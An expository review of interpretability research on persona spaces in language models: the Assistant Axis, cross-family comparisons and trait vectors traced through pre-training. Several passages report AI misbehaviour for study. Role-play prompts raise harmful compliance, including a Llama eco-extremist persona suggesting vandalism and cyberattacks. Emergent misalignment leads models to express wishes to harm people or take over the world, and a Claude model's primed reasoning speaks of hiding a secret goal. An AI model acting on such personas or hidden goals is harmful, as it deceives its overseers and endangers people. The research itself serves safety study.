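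Lu and colleagues describe Gemma's assistant as emotionally regulated and systematic, Qwen's as pedagogical and thoughtful, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm. In their lists of the five traits closest to each assistant, no trait appears in all three, and only "generous" appears in two, Qwen's and Llama's. The lists could exaggerate the differences, because each includes only five of 240 traits and a tiny change in cosine could replace "patient" with "calm". Still, the descriptions fit the trait analysis, in which Llama's PC1 is more social.

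Steering away from the assistant also brought out mostly human characters in Qwen and mostly nonhuman ones in Gemma, though Gemma sometimes used human names. Asked for its name while playing a psychologist, unsteered Gemma offered "Dr. Lex" but added that as an AI it had no real name. When steered, it answered as Dr. Evelyn Veritas and described the mind as its theatre. When playing a generalist, steered Gemma called itself a conjurer of connections.

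Some of Gemma's apparent preference for nonhuman characters may come from the scoring rules. The judge was told to count an answer as nonhuman if the speaker claimed the role, didn't mention being an AI and wasn't clearly pretending to be a person, so a vague answer such as "I am the auditor" could count. The talking gavel, however, is clearly a nonhuman character.

### Beyond the three models

All the correlations between families come from one team's measurements of three models. All three are dense transformers, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. None of the three models measured is a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering. Lu and colleagues say others should repeat the work on mixture-of-experts, reasoning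 and frontier models.

There is no obvious technical obstacle to measuring mixture-of-experts models. Beckmann and Butlin point out that each expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and role vectors are averages of that stream. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) built assistant axes for several newer models, including GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts reasoning model, and two generations of OLMo. It used the axis as a control, to check that removing a direction linked to deference to authority didn't work simply by changing the assistant's persona. That direction and the assistant axis overlapped little, with cosines between about −0.06 and 0.06.

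This shows that the axis is easy to compute in other families, but not that it coincides with the main difference between roles there, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The same applies to *Many Are My Names* (2026), which built a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts that either the assistant or a character such as Poppy, a talking dog, could plausibly answer. Extending the cross-family result would require computing PC1 in a model such as GPT-OSS and correlating its role loadings with Llama's.

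There is even less evidence on reasoning models. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) studied three of them alongside Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, which has no reasoning training. It extracted vectors for eight personas that describe ways of reasoning, such as an explorer. The effective rank of these vectors, roughly the number of independent directions they span, was between 1.85 and 3.74 out of a possible 8, so a few dimensions again cover most of the variation. In the middle of the reasoning text, the explorer was essentially absent from the non-reasoning model but not from the three reasoning models. Reasoning training may therefore change which personas a model uses while it works, but these personas are styles of thinking, not characters like a judge or a ghost.

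Qin and colleagues also studied Qwen and Llama, but with a different set of 75 social roles, which they sorted into five levels from individuals up to institutions. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, PC1 had cosines of 0.97 and 0.96, respectively, with the direction from the lowest level to the highest, and accounted for 53 and 42 per cent of the variance. The ordering of the levels also held in Qwen 3 32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The new roles therefore changed the leading dimension in the same way in both families. This supports the view that their persona spaces share a common structure, but makes it harder to treat the assistant-like dimension as the main one regardless of which roles are used.

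*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) computed role vectors for six occupations by subtracting a model's activations under its default prompt from its activations under each role prompt. The average of the six gave a shared direction, which is close to the Assistant Axis with its sign reversed but built from far fewer roles. The shared direction accounted for 36 to 76 per cent of each role vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84 per cent in Llama, so within each model the occupations moved activations partly in the same direction. The experiment steered with each part separately only in Qwen, where the shared part had a small effect. Steering with a whole role vector produced a gain of 22.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for the role-specific part, 4.4 for the shared part and 2.4 for a random direction. This need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' steering results,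 because steering along a direction that all occupations share can weaken the default identity without making the model better at any particular occupation.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) also compares two model families. Malik and ElSherief gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B six instructions: use emoji, write in capitals, answer as an Indian assistant, answer only in Chinese, refuse, and be frustrated. For each instruction, they trained a classifier to tell activations with the instruction from activations without it, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than chance. The number of directions removed shows how widely each model spreads the information, so it doesn't test whether the two models' persona spaces are similar. At layer 20, it was between 18 and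 23 in Llama and between 26 and 36 in Qwen.

Malik and ElSherief then ran principal component analysis on the six persona averages. They interpret PC1 as contrasting refusal with frustration, PC2 as concerning the two cultural identities, and PC3 as concerning style. They report an average rank correlation of 0.846 for PC1 "across both models", which is the mean of Llama's 0.876 and Qwen's 0.817. Each of those figures measures how stable the arrangement of personas stays from layer to layer within one model, not whether Llama's arrangement resembles Qwen's. Six personas would also be too few for a convincing correlation between models, and most of these are rules about format or manner. The study is still partial evidence that the two families organise personas in a stable, low-dimensional way.

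Their work also exposes a weakness in every comparison that relies on linear directions, because two families could match in the linear part of a persona and differ in the rest. After they removed all linear information about a persona from Llama, more flexible classifiers could still identify it 63 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lu and colleagues likewise suspect that a single direction misses part of what defines the assistant.

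Models within the same family can also differ. PC1 did not pick out assistant-like roles in Llama 3.1 70B, even though that model is more closely related to Llama 3.3 70B than Gemma or Qwen is. The preprint's abstract describes the Assistant Axis as the leading component of persona space across several models, but Lu and colleagues dropped this claim from the abstract of the conference version.

The comparison of families used English prompts. Within Qwen, Yoo and colleagues found that the assistant axes of languages that each make up more than 1 per cent of Common Crawl pages had a mean cosine of 0.846 with the English axis. For languages below 0.1 per cent, the mean was 0.577, and the default assistant also lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. These cosines compare directions inside one model, so they aren't on the same scale as the correlations between families. They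 suggest, though, that the families might look less alike in Swahili than in English, since each model would have had less text from which to learn the same characters.

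## Could the similarity come from the way it is measured?

Lu and colleagues used one procedure to measure all the agreement between Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They gave the three models the same 275 roles and 240 questions, which they had written with Claude Sonnet 4. A single judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, decided which answers counted as playing a role. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the roles, the questions or the judge.

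### The list of roles

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the roles on a list differ most, so a new list can give a new direction even if the model stays the same. In the imaginary model A, whose roles were a consultant, reviewer, bard and ghost, PC1 lay almost along the axis of the first number in each activation, and the default assistant at (5, 0) lay beyond every role. If a teenager at (4, 6) and a government ministry at (3, −6) replace the bard and the ghost, the four roles average (3.5, 0). After centring, the sum of squares is 1 along the first axis and 74 along the second, so PC1 is now about 5.4 degrees from the second axis and runs from the ministry to the teenager. The default assistant falls almost exactly in the middle of PC1. The Assistant Axis, now (1.5, 0), has a cosine of 0.09 with PC1, down from 0.999.

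Real models behave similarly. When Qin and colleagues used 75 social roles, PC1 in Qwen and Llama models ran from individuals to institutions. If a list includes leviathans and wraiths as well as examiners and analysts, any model that can write in both voices will probably produce a PC1 that runs from the professional to the fantastical.

However, the list can't fully determine where the default assistant falls on PC1, because the component analysis didn't include that assistant. A model whose default character was a wry storyteller could have the same PC1, with that character in the middle. The default assistant's place on the consultants' side is not very surprising, since an AI helper resembles a consultant more than a ghost on almost any measure. Its position within 0.03 of the end is more informative.

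The analysis of 240 character traits is a partial control. It replaced all the roles with traits, and its main direction still separated calm, conscientious characters from flippant or bitter ones. But Lu and colleagues wrote the trait list with Claude Sonnet 4 too, and it has a similar mix of sober and flamboyant entries. The questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", are also meant to draw different answers from an acerbic character and a diplomatic one. A request for a spreadsheet formula would leave less room for character, so the procedure probably makes personas look further apart than they are in ordinary use.

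The judge may also have added to the agreement. A role needed only ten suitable answers out of 1,200 to get a vector, and the component analysis combined the vectors for full and partial performances. The 275 roles can have at most 275 vectors for full performances, so at least 173 of Gemma's 448 vectors must come from partial ones, along with at least 188 of Qwen's 463 and 102 of Llama's 377. In a partial performance the model still presents itself as an AI, so a large part of the data probably lies closer to the default assistant for reasons mostly unrelated to which roles are on the list. This may have pulled PC1 towards the assistant in all three models. The trait vectors contain no such mixture and still gave a similar main direction, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation.

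Rerunning the analysis on only full performances would remove that problem. To test whether the result depends on the list, researchers could draw many lists at random from a large pool that Claude did not write, including some lists of only ordinary people. They could then count how often the default assistant still falls at one end of PC1.

### The style of the text

A role vector is an average over the text of many answers, so it reflects the style of the text as well as the character speaking. Averaging removes the effect of topic but not of style, because a ghost is theatrical on every question and an accountant is sober on nearly all of them. PC1 might therefore measure only how theatrical the prose is, with the default assistant at the sober end because developers train it to write plainly.

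Several of Lu and colleagues' results fit this reading. Strong steering away from the assistant produced poetic prose, and in ordinary conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice moved the models in the same direction. They also ran about 15,000 user messages per model through a separate, small text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A simple regression on the numbers for the user's message alone accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the reply fell on the Assistant Axis.

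The stricter test would embed all 330,000 of Llama's role-played answers with a text embedding model, average the results by role, find PC1 of those averages, and correlate its loadings with the loadings from Qwen's activations. The loadings from any two families' activations correlate above 0.92. If the text embeddings did about as well, the agreement between families would show only that the three models write similar answers for the same roles. A clearly lower correlation would mean that the activations contain information about the speaker that the embeddings miss. It would also help to have Qwen read Llama's answers. Gemma's base model has already produced nearly the same components from reading the post-trained model's answers.

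Another control would separate style from persona by prompting the model to answer as a ghost in bullet points and as a consultant in verse. If PC1 measures style, the consultant's vector should move towards the bards' vectors.

Steering provides some evidence against a purely stylistic reading. When prompted to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kind of question without such a prompt. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate, mostly by changing the advice. When Llama played an eco-extremist and a user asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Steering along a direction that held only style would have produced the same advice in plainer prose.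 The Assistant Axis must therefore carry more than style, although style could still account for much of the spread between roles.

### What the subtraction guarantees

The formula for the Assistant Axis gives a direction in any model, so finding an axis in two families is not evidence that they are alike. Finding the default assistant on the positive side of the average role isn't evidence either, because the formula subtracts the average role from the default assistant, which puts the assistant on that side.

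The way Lu and colleagues recorded the default assistant also builds in some of the axis's meaning. They asked the 240 questions with no system prompt and with four different system prompts that told the model to behave normally, such as "You are a large language model" or "Respond as yourself". The role answers used in the subtraction were ones in which the model didn't mention being an AI. Any model that follows instructions would show a difference between those two sets of answers. Building the axis with only the default answers recorded without a system prompt would show how much this matters.

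The axis matches PC1, the roles' loadings agree across model families, and steering changes behaviour. These are the informative findings because they could have turned out differently.

The Assistant Axis is not the only direction that closely matches PC1. In the original model A, subtracting the average role from the bard gives a direction with a cosine of −0.93 with PC1, so a "Bard Axis" would match PC1 nearly as well, apart from the sign. A high cosine shows that a character differs from the average role in the main way that roles differ from each other, and many characters do. The default assistant is unusual because it lies so near the end of PC1 while remaining unremarkable on the other components. This result was not inevitable, since it did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B.

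The mismatch between the main and appendix lists of Gemma's roles leaves some doubt about which Gemma model the loading correlations describe. It extends beyond PC1, since all thirty Gemma entries in the main table of the January 2026 preprint, five at each end of PC1, PC2 and PC3, match the appendix column for the *base* model. If the correlations also used the base model's components, this would make little difference for PC1, because the PC1 directions of the two Gemma models have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

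The later components could change more. The post-trained Gemma's PC3 has the avatar, the virus and the simulacrum at one end and the fool and the procrastinator at the other. Llama's PC2 also runs from the avatar to the fool and the procrastinator. Gemma's PC3 may therefore be a version of Llama's PC2, which a comparison of PC2 with PC2 would miss. Lu and colleagues published their code, so rerunning the comparison with the post-trained model would settle the question.

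Steering experiments need their own control, because almost any strong push on a model's activations changes what it writes. *Many Are My Names* steered Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, along 50 random directions at each of three layers. Its judge rated the effect as consistent for 36 of the 50 directions at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Most of these effects were hard to describe, and none brought out the assistant. A specific change under steering, such as a model that stops or starts calling itself an AI, is therefore much stronger evidence of what a direction means than a visible change alone, which is weak evidence.

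### A check with sparse autoencoders

A method that doesn't start from a list of roles can test whether the assistant's place in the model is a product of the list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction the network has learned, and each f is a strength that is either zero or positive. For the Gemma model, K is about 65,000. Training favours sums with few nonzero terms, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A direction together with its strength is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as heavy machinery or a childlike tone. There are far more features than numbers in the activation, so features generally overlap, unlike principal components, which are few and at right angles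 to each other.

*Many Are My Names* compared 7,500 samples in which the model answered as the default assistant, 30,000 in which it played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and 5,000 in which it wrote a story. Most of the features come from the few tokens between the user's message and the reply, so the style of the reply can't have produced them. To guard against features that only track the wording of a prompt, the study also replaced "You are" with phrases such as "Respond as" and kept a feature only if it stayed active.

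After this filtering, 108 features remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Only 15 of them brought out the assistant when used for steering. Some added its habits, such as offering help or comforting the user, and others added its identity, such as being a language model. The habit features were active in an average of 81.8 per cent of the default assistant's samples and 56.6 per cent of the role-play samples. In stories, habit and identity features were active in at most 2.2 per cent of samples, with one exception at layer 9. The study concludes that role-played personas keep a core of the assistant that story characters lack.

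The shared habits are weaker evidence than the shared identity features. The users in the dataset were expressing emotions such as stress or joy, and a feature for validating feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and all four characters. Anyone replying to an upset person might validate their feelings, whereas the narrator of a story has nobody to comfort. The users' emotions explain the identity features less easily. A feature tied to being Gemma, a language model from Google, was active in 11 to 67.7 per cent of samples depending on the character, even though a dog called Poppy has no obvious connection to Google.

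The same analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders that another team had trained, gave a similar pattern. The assistant's features were active in 74.2 per cent of the default assistant's samples, 56.4 per cent of role-play samples and at most 0.1 per cent of stories. This second kind of agreement between families is independent of PCA but depends on using the same four characters and English prompts in both models.

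The Assistant Axis measures a role's distance from the default assistant as one number, but the feature counts suggest that this distance combines several changes. A persona loses some of the assistant's features, gains features of its own, such as Jamy's "gritty" tone, and enters what the study calls Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of describing how it would play it.

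Two features at layer 9 are closely connected with this mode. One works almost like a switch. It was active in 7.7 per cent of the default assistant's samples and in 90.8 to 100 per cent of the samples for each of the four characters, with similar strength whenever it was active. The other stays active over stretches of a character's speech, on 21 to 43 per cent of tokens. Averaging over a whole answer turns this on-and-off activity into a graded value, so the averaging may explain some of the smooth spacing of roles along the Assistant Axis.

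The second of these features was active in 45 per cent of the samples for Jane, the teacher, but in at least 97.5 per cent of those for the robot, the dog and the janitor. It groups the janitor with the dog, perhaps because both have very distinctive voices, whereas a scale from professional to fantastical would put him near the teacher.

The study also found that style and speaker are hard to separate inside the model. Suppressing 11 features for vivid, literary prose brought back the assistant's manner or commentary, and no feature changed only the assistant's way of speaking. A control that removed all traces of style from the role vectors might therefore remove part of the character too.

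### A curved space of personas

Principal components and the Assistant Axis are straight lines, and a straight line measures distance well only if the space isn't too curved. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used a different list of about 2,000 personas, with 1,500 from a collection of synthetic descriptions and 500 literary characters, and had the models answer 40 questions adapted from personality questionnaires. For each persona, they averaged the activations at the last token of the answers and subtracted the activations from a neutral prompt.

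They first estimated how many independent directions a persona can move in when it changes slightly. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but an ant on it can walk in only two. The estimates were 20 to 23 dimensions for personas in Llama, 17 to 20 in Qwen and 15 to 17 in Mistral. These numbers are consistent with the 4 to 19 components that covered 70 per cent of the variance in the larger models, because personas can vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others.

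They then measured curvature between neighbouring personas x and y:

curvature = 1 − W(x, y) / d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between personas x and y, and W is the average distance the personas around x would have to move to match those around y. The curvature is positive if the two neighbourhoods are closer together than x and y themselves, as on a sphere, and negative if they are further apart, as on a saddle. Professional personas tended to have positive curvature and form tight clusters, while fictional characters had negative curvature and were isolated. The difference remained when Xu and colleagues compared only personas in equally crowded parts of the space.

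If this holds for the larger models, the assistant's end of the axis is a single region, while the other end is made up of scattered regions. That would fit the lists of extreme roles in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. All three lists include the evaluator and the reviewer at the assistant's end, but they have no role in common at the other end.

To see whether the curvature matters for behaviour, Xu and colleagues had the personas answer 150 questions about concrete situations. For a given persona, they picked one that behaved very similarly and one that behaved very differently, and checked whether the similar one was also closer in the activations, which would happen half the time by chance. The similar one was closer in 60.8 to 62.1 per cent of cases by straight-line distance, and in 65.9 to 68.2 per cent by distance along the curved surface. Using the curved distance added 11 to 12 percentage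 points where the curved and straight paths differed most, but only 1 to 1.5 points where the space was nearly flat.

Straight-line distance still scored 58.8 to 60.2 per cent on the multiple-choice questions alone, where prose style plays no part. The activations therefore hold some information about what a persona would choose as well as how it would sound, but not much, given that each test set a very similar persona against a very different one.

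A curved space can still have a longest straight direction. On this evidence, the Assistant Axis would be a reasonable approximation near the default assistant and a worse one among the fictional characters. Steering in a straight line can also lead out of the region where personas lie. When Xu and colleagues moved between two personas along a straight path, the intermediate points were further from any observed persona, and the text generated there was less consistent, than when they followed the surface.

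The contrast between professional and fictional personas has the same weakness here as in the original role list, because the split was already in the pool. The literary characters came from a separate source, and Xu and colleagues favoured those with rare combinations of traits. However, the pool would allow a direct test of the role-list objection. Subtracting the neutral prompt puts the default assistant at zero, so one could compute PC1 for only the 1,500 personas that are not literary characters and check whether zero still falls at one end.

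## How much of the structure exists before post-training?

If Gemma, Qwen and Llama have similar persona spaces because they learned from the same kinds of text, the main dimension should already exist in a base model. This is hard to check because the usual method involves telling a model which character to play, and base models don't reliably follow instructions. Researchers instead have a base model read answers written by a post-trained model, steer a base model along a direction found in its post-trained version, or describe a character in the third person and let the base model continue the text.

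### A base model reads the answers

Lu and colleagues could try the reading test on Gemma 2 27B because Google has published both a base and a post-trained version. They gave base Gemma the role-played answers that post-trained Gemma had written, averaged base Gemma's activations for each role and repeated the component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of post-trained Gemma. The default assistant again fell at one end of PC1. For each role, the two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

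Cosines between a base model and its post-trained version make sense because post-training adjusts the base model's parameters, so each number in an activation mostly keeps its meaning. The same would not be true between Qwen and Llama. As separate evidence that meanings carry over from the base model, Marks and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder trained on it usually still works on the post-trained version.

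The 0.99 is the least informative of these figures, because all the role vectors share a large common part and Lu and colleagues seem to have compared them before removing it. In the imaginary model A, the consultant at (4, 1) and the bard at (−3, 1) point in nearly opposite directions. If every answer also added 50 to the second number, they would move to (4, 51) and (−3, 51), and their cosine would be 0.99. A high cosine for the same role in two models therefore means little unless different roles have clearly lower cosines. The component cosines are the fairer measure because they come from centred vectors.

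Even the results from base Gemma show less than they seem to, because base Gemma wrote none of the text. The answers had already fixed how each character sounds, how far apart the characters are and how the default assistant talks. A ghost's answers are more theatrical than an accountant's, and any model that predicts text well has to register that difference, even if it couldn't write the answers itself. The results are evidence that base Gemma arranges these texts along nearly the same main line, so post-training did not have to create the line. They don't show that base Gemma would spread its own characters along it.

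A useful control would be to run the same answers through a barely trained network and correlate its role loadings with Gemma's. If the loadings agreed, the arrangement would come from the vocabulary of the answers, and we could infer very little from the 0.93 about what Gemma learned in pre-training.

### Steering a base model while it writes

In their other test, Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activations of the two base versions as they completed sentences with openings such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". A base model finishes such a sentence as whoever seems likely to have begun it, which might be a nurse, a pastor or a character in a novel.

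They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each completion in a few words and sorted the summaries under eight to ten broad labels. Only the first three traits counted when a completion listed more. If a label covers 10 per cent of the 400 completions, its share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone would seldom change that share by more than about four points between two strengths.

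Steering towards the assistant end made both models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual or religious purposes much less often. Their self-descriptions also shifted towards agreeable traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer extraverted traits, such as energetic and outgoing, and fewer neurotic ones, such as anxious and impatient, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness, such as creative and curious.

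Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful human characters from pre-training, and that post-training later adds other associations, including being an AI. The human therapists fit this account, as does the drop in religious purposes, since pushing post-trained models the opposite way brought out the mystical voice. If post-training had created the direction, it would have no obvious reason to produce a sensible shift in base models from two companies.

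There are some reasons for caution. The prompt "My job is to" favours occupations such as consultant over characters such as wraith, even without steering. Random directions can also have consistent effects, as *Many Are My Names* found in a small Gemma model, so the natural comparison is with random pushes of the same size. The steering direction also came from the post-trained models.

In post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 did not clearly pick out assistant-like characters, but the Assistant Axis from the same model still moved its base version towards helpful professions. The base model therefore has a meaningful direction from other characters to helpful ones, though this may not be the main way its characters differ.

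### Trait directions early in pre-training

Finding out when a base model's structure formed requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four character traits in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the smaller Olmo 3 model. The traits were evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

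They adapted Chen and colleagues' method for persona vectors by describing a character called Alex instead of instructing the model. In one description Alex operates with a clear intent to cause harm, and in the opposite one he has a strong ethical compass. The model then continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Twenty such situations and five wordings of each description gave 100 continuations for each description. They kept the filtering by a judge and the subtraction the same. The base model writes the continuations itself, and nothing in the procedure comes from its post-trained version.

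To test each vector v, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with

h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

where μ is the average length of the activations in the model that they steer. The strength c is then a fraction of the usual activation length. They needed this because activation lengths change a great deal during pre-training, and a push of fixed size could be violent in one checkpoint and negligible in another.

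Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. The directions may have existed sooner, but the model's earlier text was either incoherent or didn't express the trait, so there was nothing to average. The Olmo team adds instruction data much later, in midtraining, so those data can't explain the early vectors. The web text itself may have included some chatbot writing, though.

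The four traits emerged at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour demands more skill with language. That is plausible, but four traits are too few to establish the pattern, and humour was easier to steer in the second model they tried.

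The vectors also changed direction during pre-training, mostly early on. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end. Sadism became more common in the evil continuations early in pre-training, while a sycophantic habit of avoiding problems instead of naming them became rarer throughout.

An early vector 73 degrees from the final one can still steer the finished model, partly because a step of length 1 along it moves the activation 0.3 along the final direction. Another reason is that a trait has more than one direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil from the finished base model in two more ways, from short dialogues in which Alex speaks and from stories that the model continues. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, but each vector steered the model on all three kinds of text. The table gives the average rise in the evil score,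 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The unsteered scores were between 1.3 and 1.9, so the vectors clearly have an effect, but after a rise of 11 points on a 100-point scale, most of the text still shows little of the trait. The vector from dialogues wasn't even the best one for steering dialogues. The choice of judge mattered much less than the kind of text. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the two vectors for the same trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. Several quite different directions can evidently bring out the same trait, and the Assistant Axis, which comes from one prompt format, may also be one of several that would work.

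### What post-training does to inherited directions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues next applied the vectors from the base checkpoints to three versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Vectors from early in pre-training still raised the corresponding traits in the fully post-trained model, and later vectors generally had larger effects. This suggests that post-training did not replace the old representation of these traits with a new one, since the old vectors should then have stopped working.

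Post-training mostly changed how much effect a push had. After supervised fine-tuning, only impoliteness became harder to bring out, which makes sense if the example answers are polite. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out at the preference stage, when the training pairs begin to penalise harmful answers. Reinforcement learning added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

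The experiment does not fully support that summary. A smaller steering effect could mean that the trait is weaker, but it could also mean that the trait's direction has shifted slightly, or that the model has learned a separate habit, such as refusing, that interferes with steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite other work in which models encode refusal and harm along different directions.

Repeating the experiment on Apertus-8B, which differs from OLMo in training text, tokenizer and recipe, gave broadly similar results. Usable vectors already existed at its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of pre-training. They transferred to the post-trained Apertus, which generally suppressed the traits less than OLMo did. Evil was the exception, as vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on that trait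 in the post-trained model.

These results concern single traits. Four trait vectors can't reveal the main dimension among hundreds of characters, and developers try to suppress three of the four traits. Researchers could look for that dimension in OLMo's public checkpoints by describing 275 characters in the third person at each checkpoint, having the model write as each one, and seeing when PC1 begins to separate reviewers from bards. For now, the evidence suggests that some components of character form early and mostly persist, and that a finished base model arranges existing role-play along nearly the same axis as its post-trained version.

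### The same two axes in human judgements

Pre-training may produce such a line because human writing already contains it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tests this with ratings from an online quiz, in which about 3.4 million volunteers judged more than 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The study correlated every pair of scales across the characters, so two scales are related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The result is a map of which traits people think go together.

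To make the second map, the study had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct play characters from each end of 385 scales. One prompt might cast it as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", in an everyday situation. For each scale, the study subtracted the average activation at one end from the average at the other to get a vector, then correlated the vectors with one another. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the two maps correlated at 0.765. None of 10,000 comparisons with the model's traits shuffled produced a correlation close to that.

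Some of this agreement could be trivial, because any model would associate near-synonyms such as *kind* and *caring*. Removing pairs from clusters of near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.708. The character names matter more. The volunteers and the model both learned about Baelish from the same books and television series, so his name could lead both to the same traits. On a common set of 220 scales, dropping the names reduced the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635. The remaining correlation is still strong, but the drop shows that part of the match depends on particular famous characters.

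In a principal component analysis of the 385 trait vectors, one component explains 37 per cent of the variance and another explains 22 per cent, while no other component reaches 10 per cent. The larger one separates knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy and precise from vague, and the other separates warm from cold and kind from cruel. They resemble the intellectual and social axes that the psychologists Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan found in 1968 in people's judgements of how similar trait words are. Nobody gave Qwen this scheme, and the study built each trait vector separately.

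These axes may also help explain why the first trait component differs between families. The regulated-to-reactive PC1 of Gemma and Qwen sounds more like the intellectual axis, and Llama's agreeable-to-antagonistic PC1 sounds more like the social one. If both axes exist in every family and explain similar shares of the variance, a modest difference in training could blend them or change which comes first. This is a guess based on the trait names, but researchers could check it by correlating Llama's PC1 with each of Qwen's top two components.

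The study also suggests that any capable learner would extract this structure from how people describe and anticipate one another, but this hasn't been tested. If it's true, models from Google, Alibaba and Meta could share the structure without training on the same web pages or copying from each other, because any large body of human writing would be enough. The study used a post-trained model, so the obvious next step would be to repeat the measurement on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The study doesn't show that Qwen uses this geometry when it writes.

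The study also ran dialogue from 256 other fictional characters through Qwen and compared the resulting profiles with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation across all 385 scales was 0.33. Most of the poor matches were characters whose speech doesn't reflect their personality. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, although people who know the story rate him as a warm companion. This suggests that the directions follow how someone talks, so the doubt about whether PC1 measures prose style or character applies to them too.

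### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the name persona selection model to their view of the assistant as one character that post-training picks out, and refines, from the many that a base model can play. The selection half of the claim amounts to updating on evidence:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Each training example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have written it. Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to a careful professional, who would write insecure code 5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent to a saboteur, who would write it 60 per cent of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the saboteur's probability to 0.06 / (0.045 + 0.06), or 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real training adjusts millions of parameters instead of two probabilities, but they illustrate why a few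 narrow examples might change a whole character.

Something like this happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code for ordinary requests. The models went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This broad change largely disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. The formula also accounts for this. If the professional and the saboteur would both comply with such a request, say 80 per cent of the time, the example favours neither, and the probability of the saboteur stays at 10 per cent.

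In another experiment, a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When told to be Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues read this as evidence about a character that a model learns from a description instead of a demonstration.

Their evidence from inside the models bears more directly on whether the assistant inherits its traits from pretraining. Earlier work on a Claude model found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were active on passages in which people behave that way. Strengthening those features made the assistant behave that way too. These results suggest that post-training reused what the model had already learned about people rather than building the assistant's traits from scratch.

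They also cite behaviour that no developer would plausibly have trained for. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to play worse when it did. In both cases the model seems to have acted as a character in that position would.

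Marks and colleagues describe two extreme positions on whether the model has aims of its own behind the assistant. One uses the internet image of the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the assistant as a friendly mask to serve its own ends. The other compares the model to an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. On either view the assistant could consist of characters from pre-training, so the choice between them has limited bearing on the question of inherited structure.

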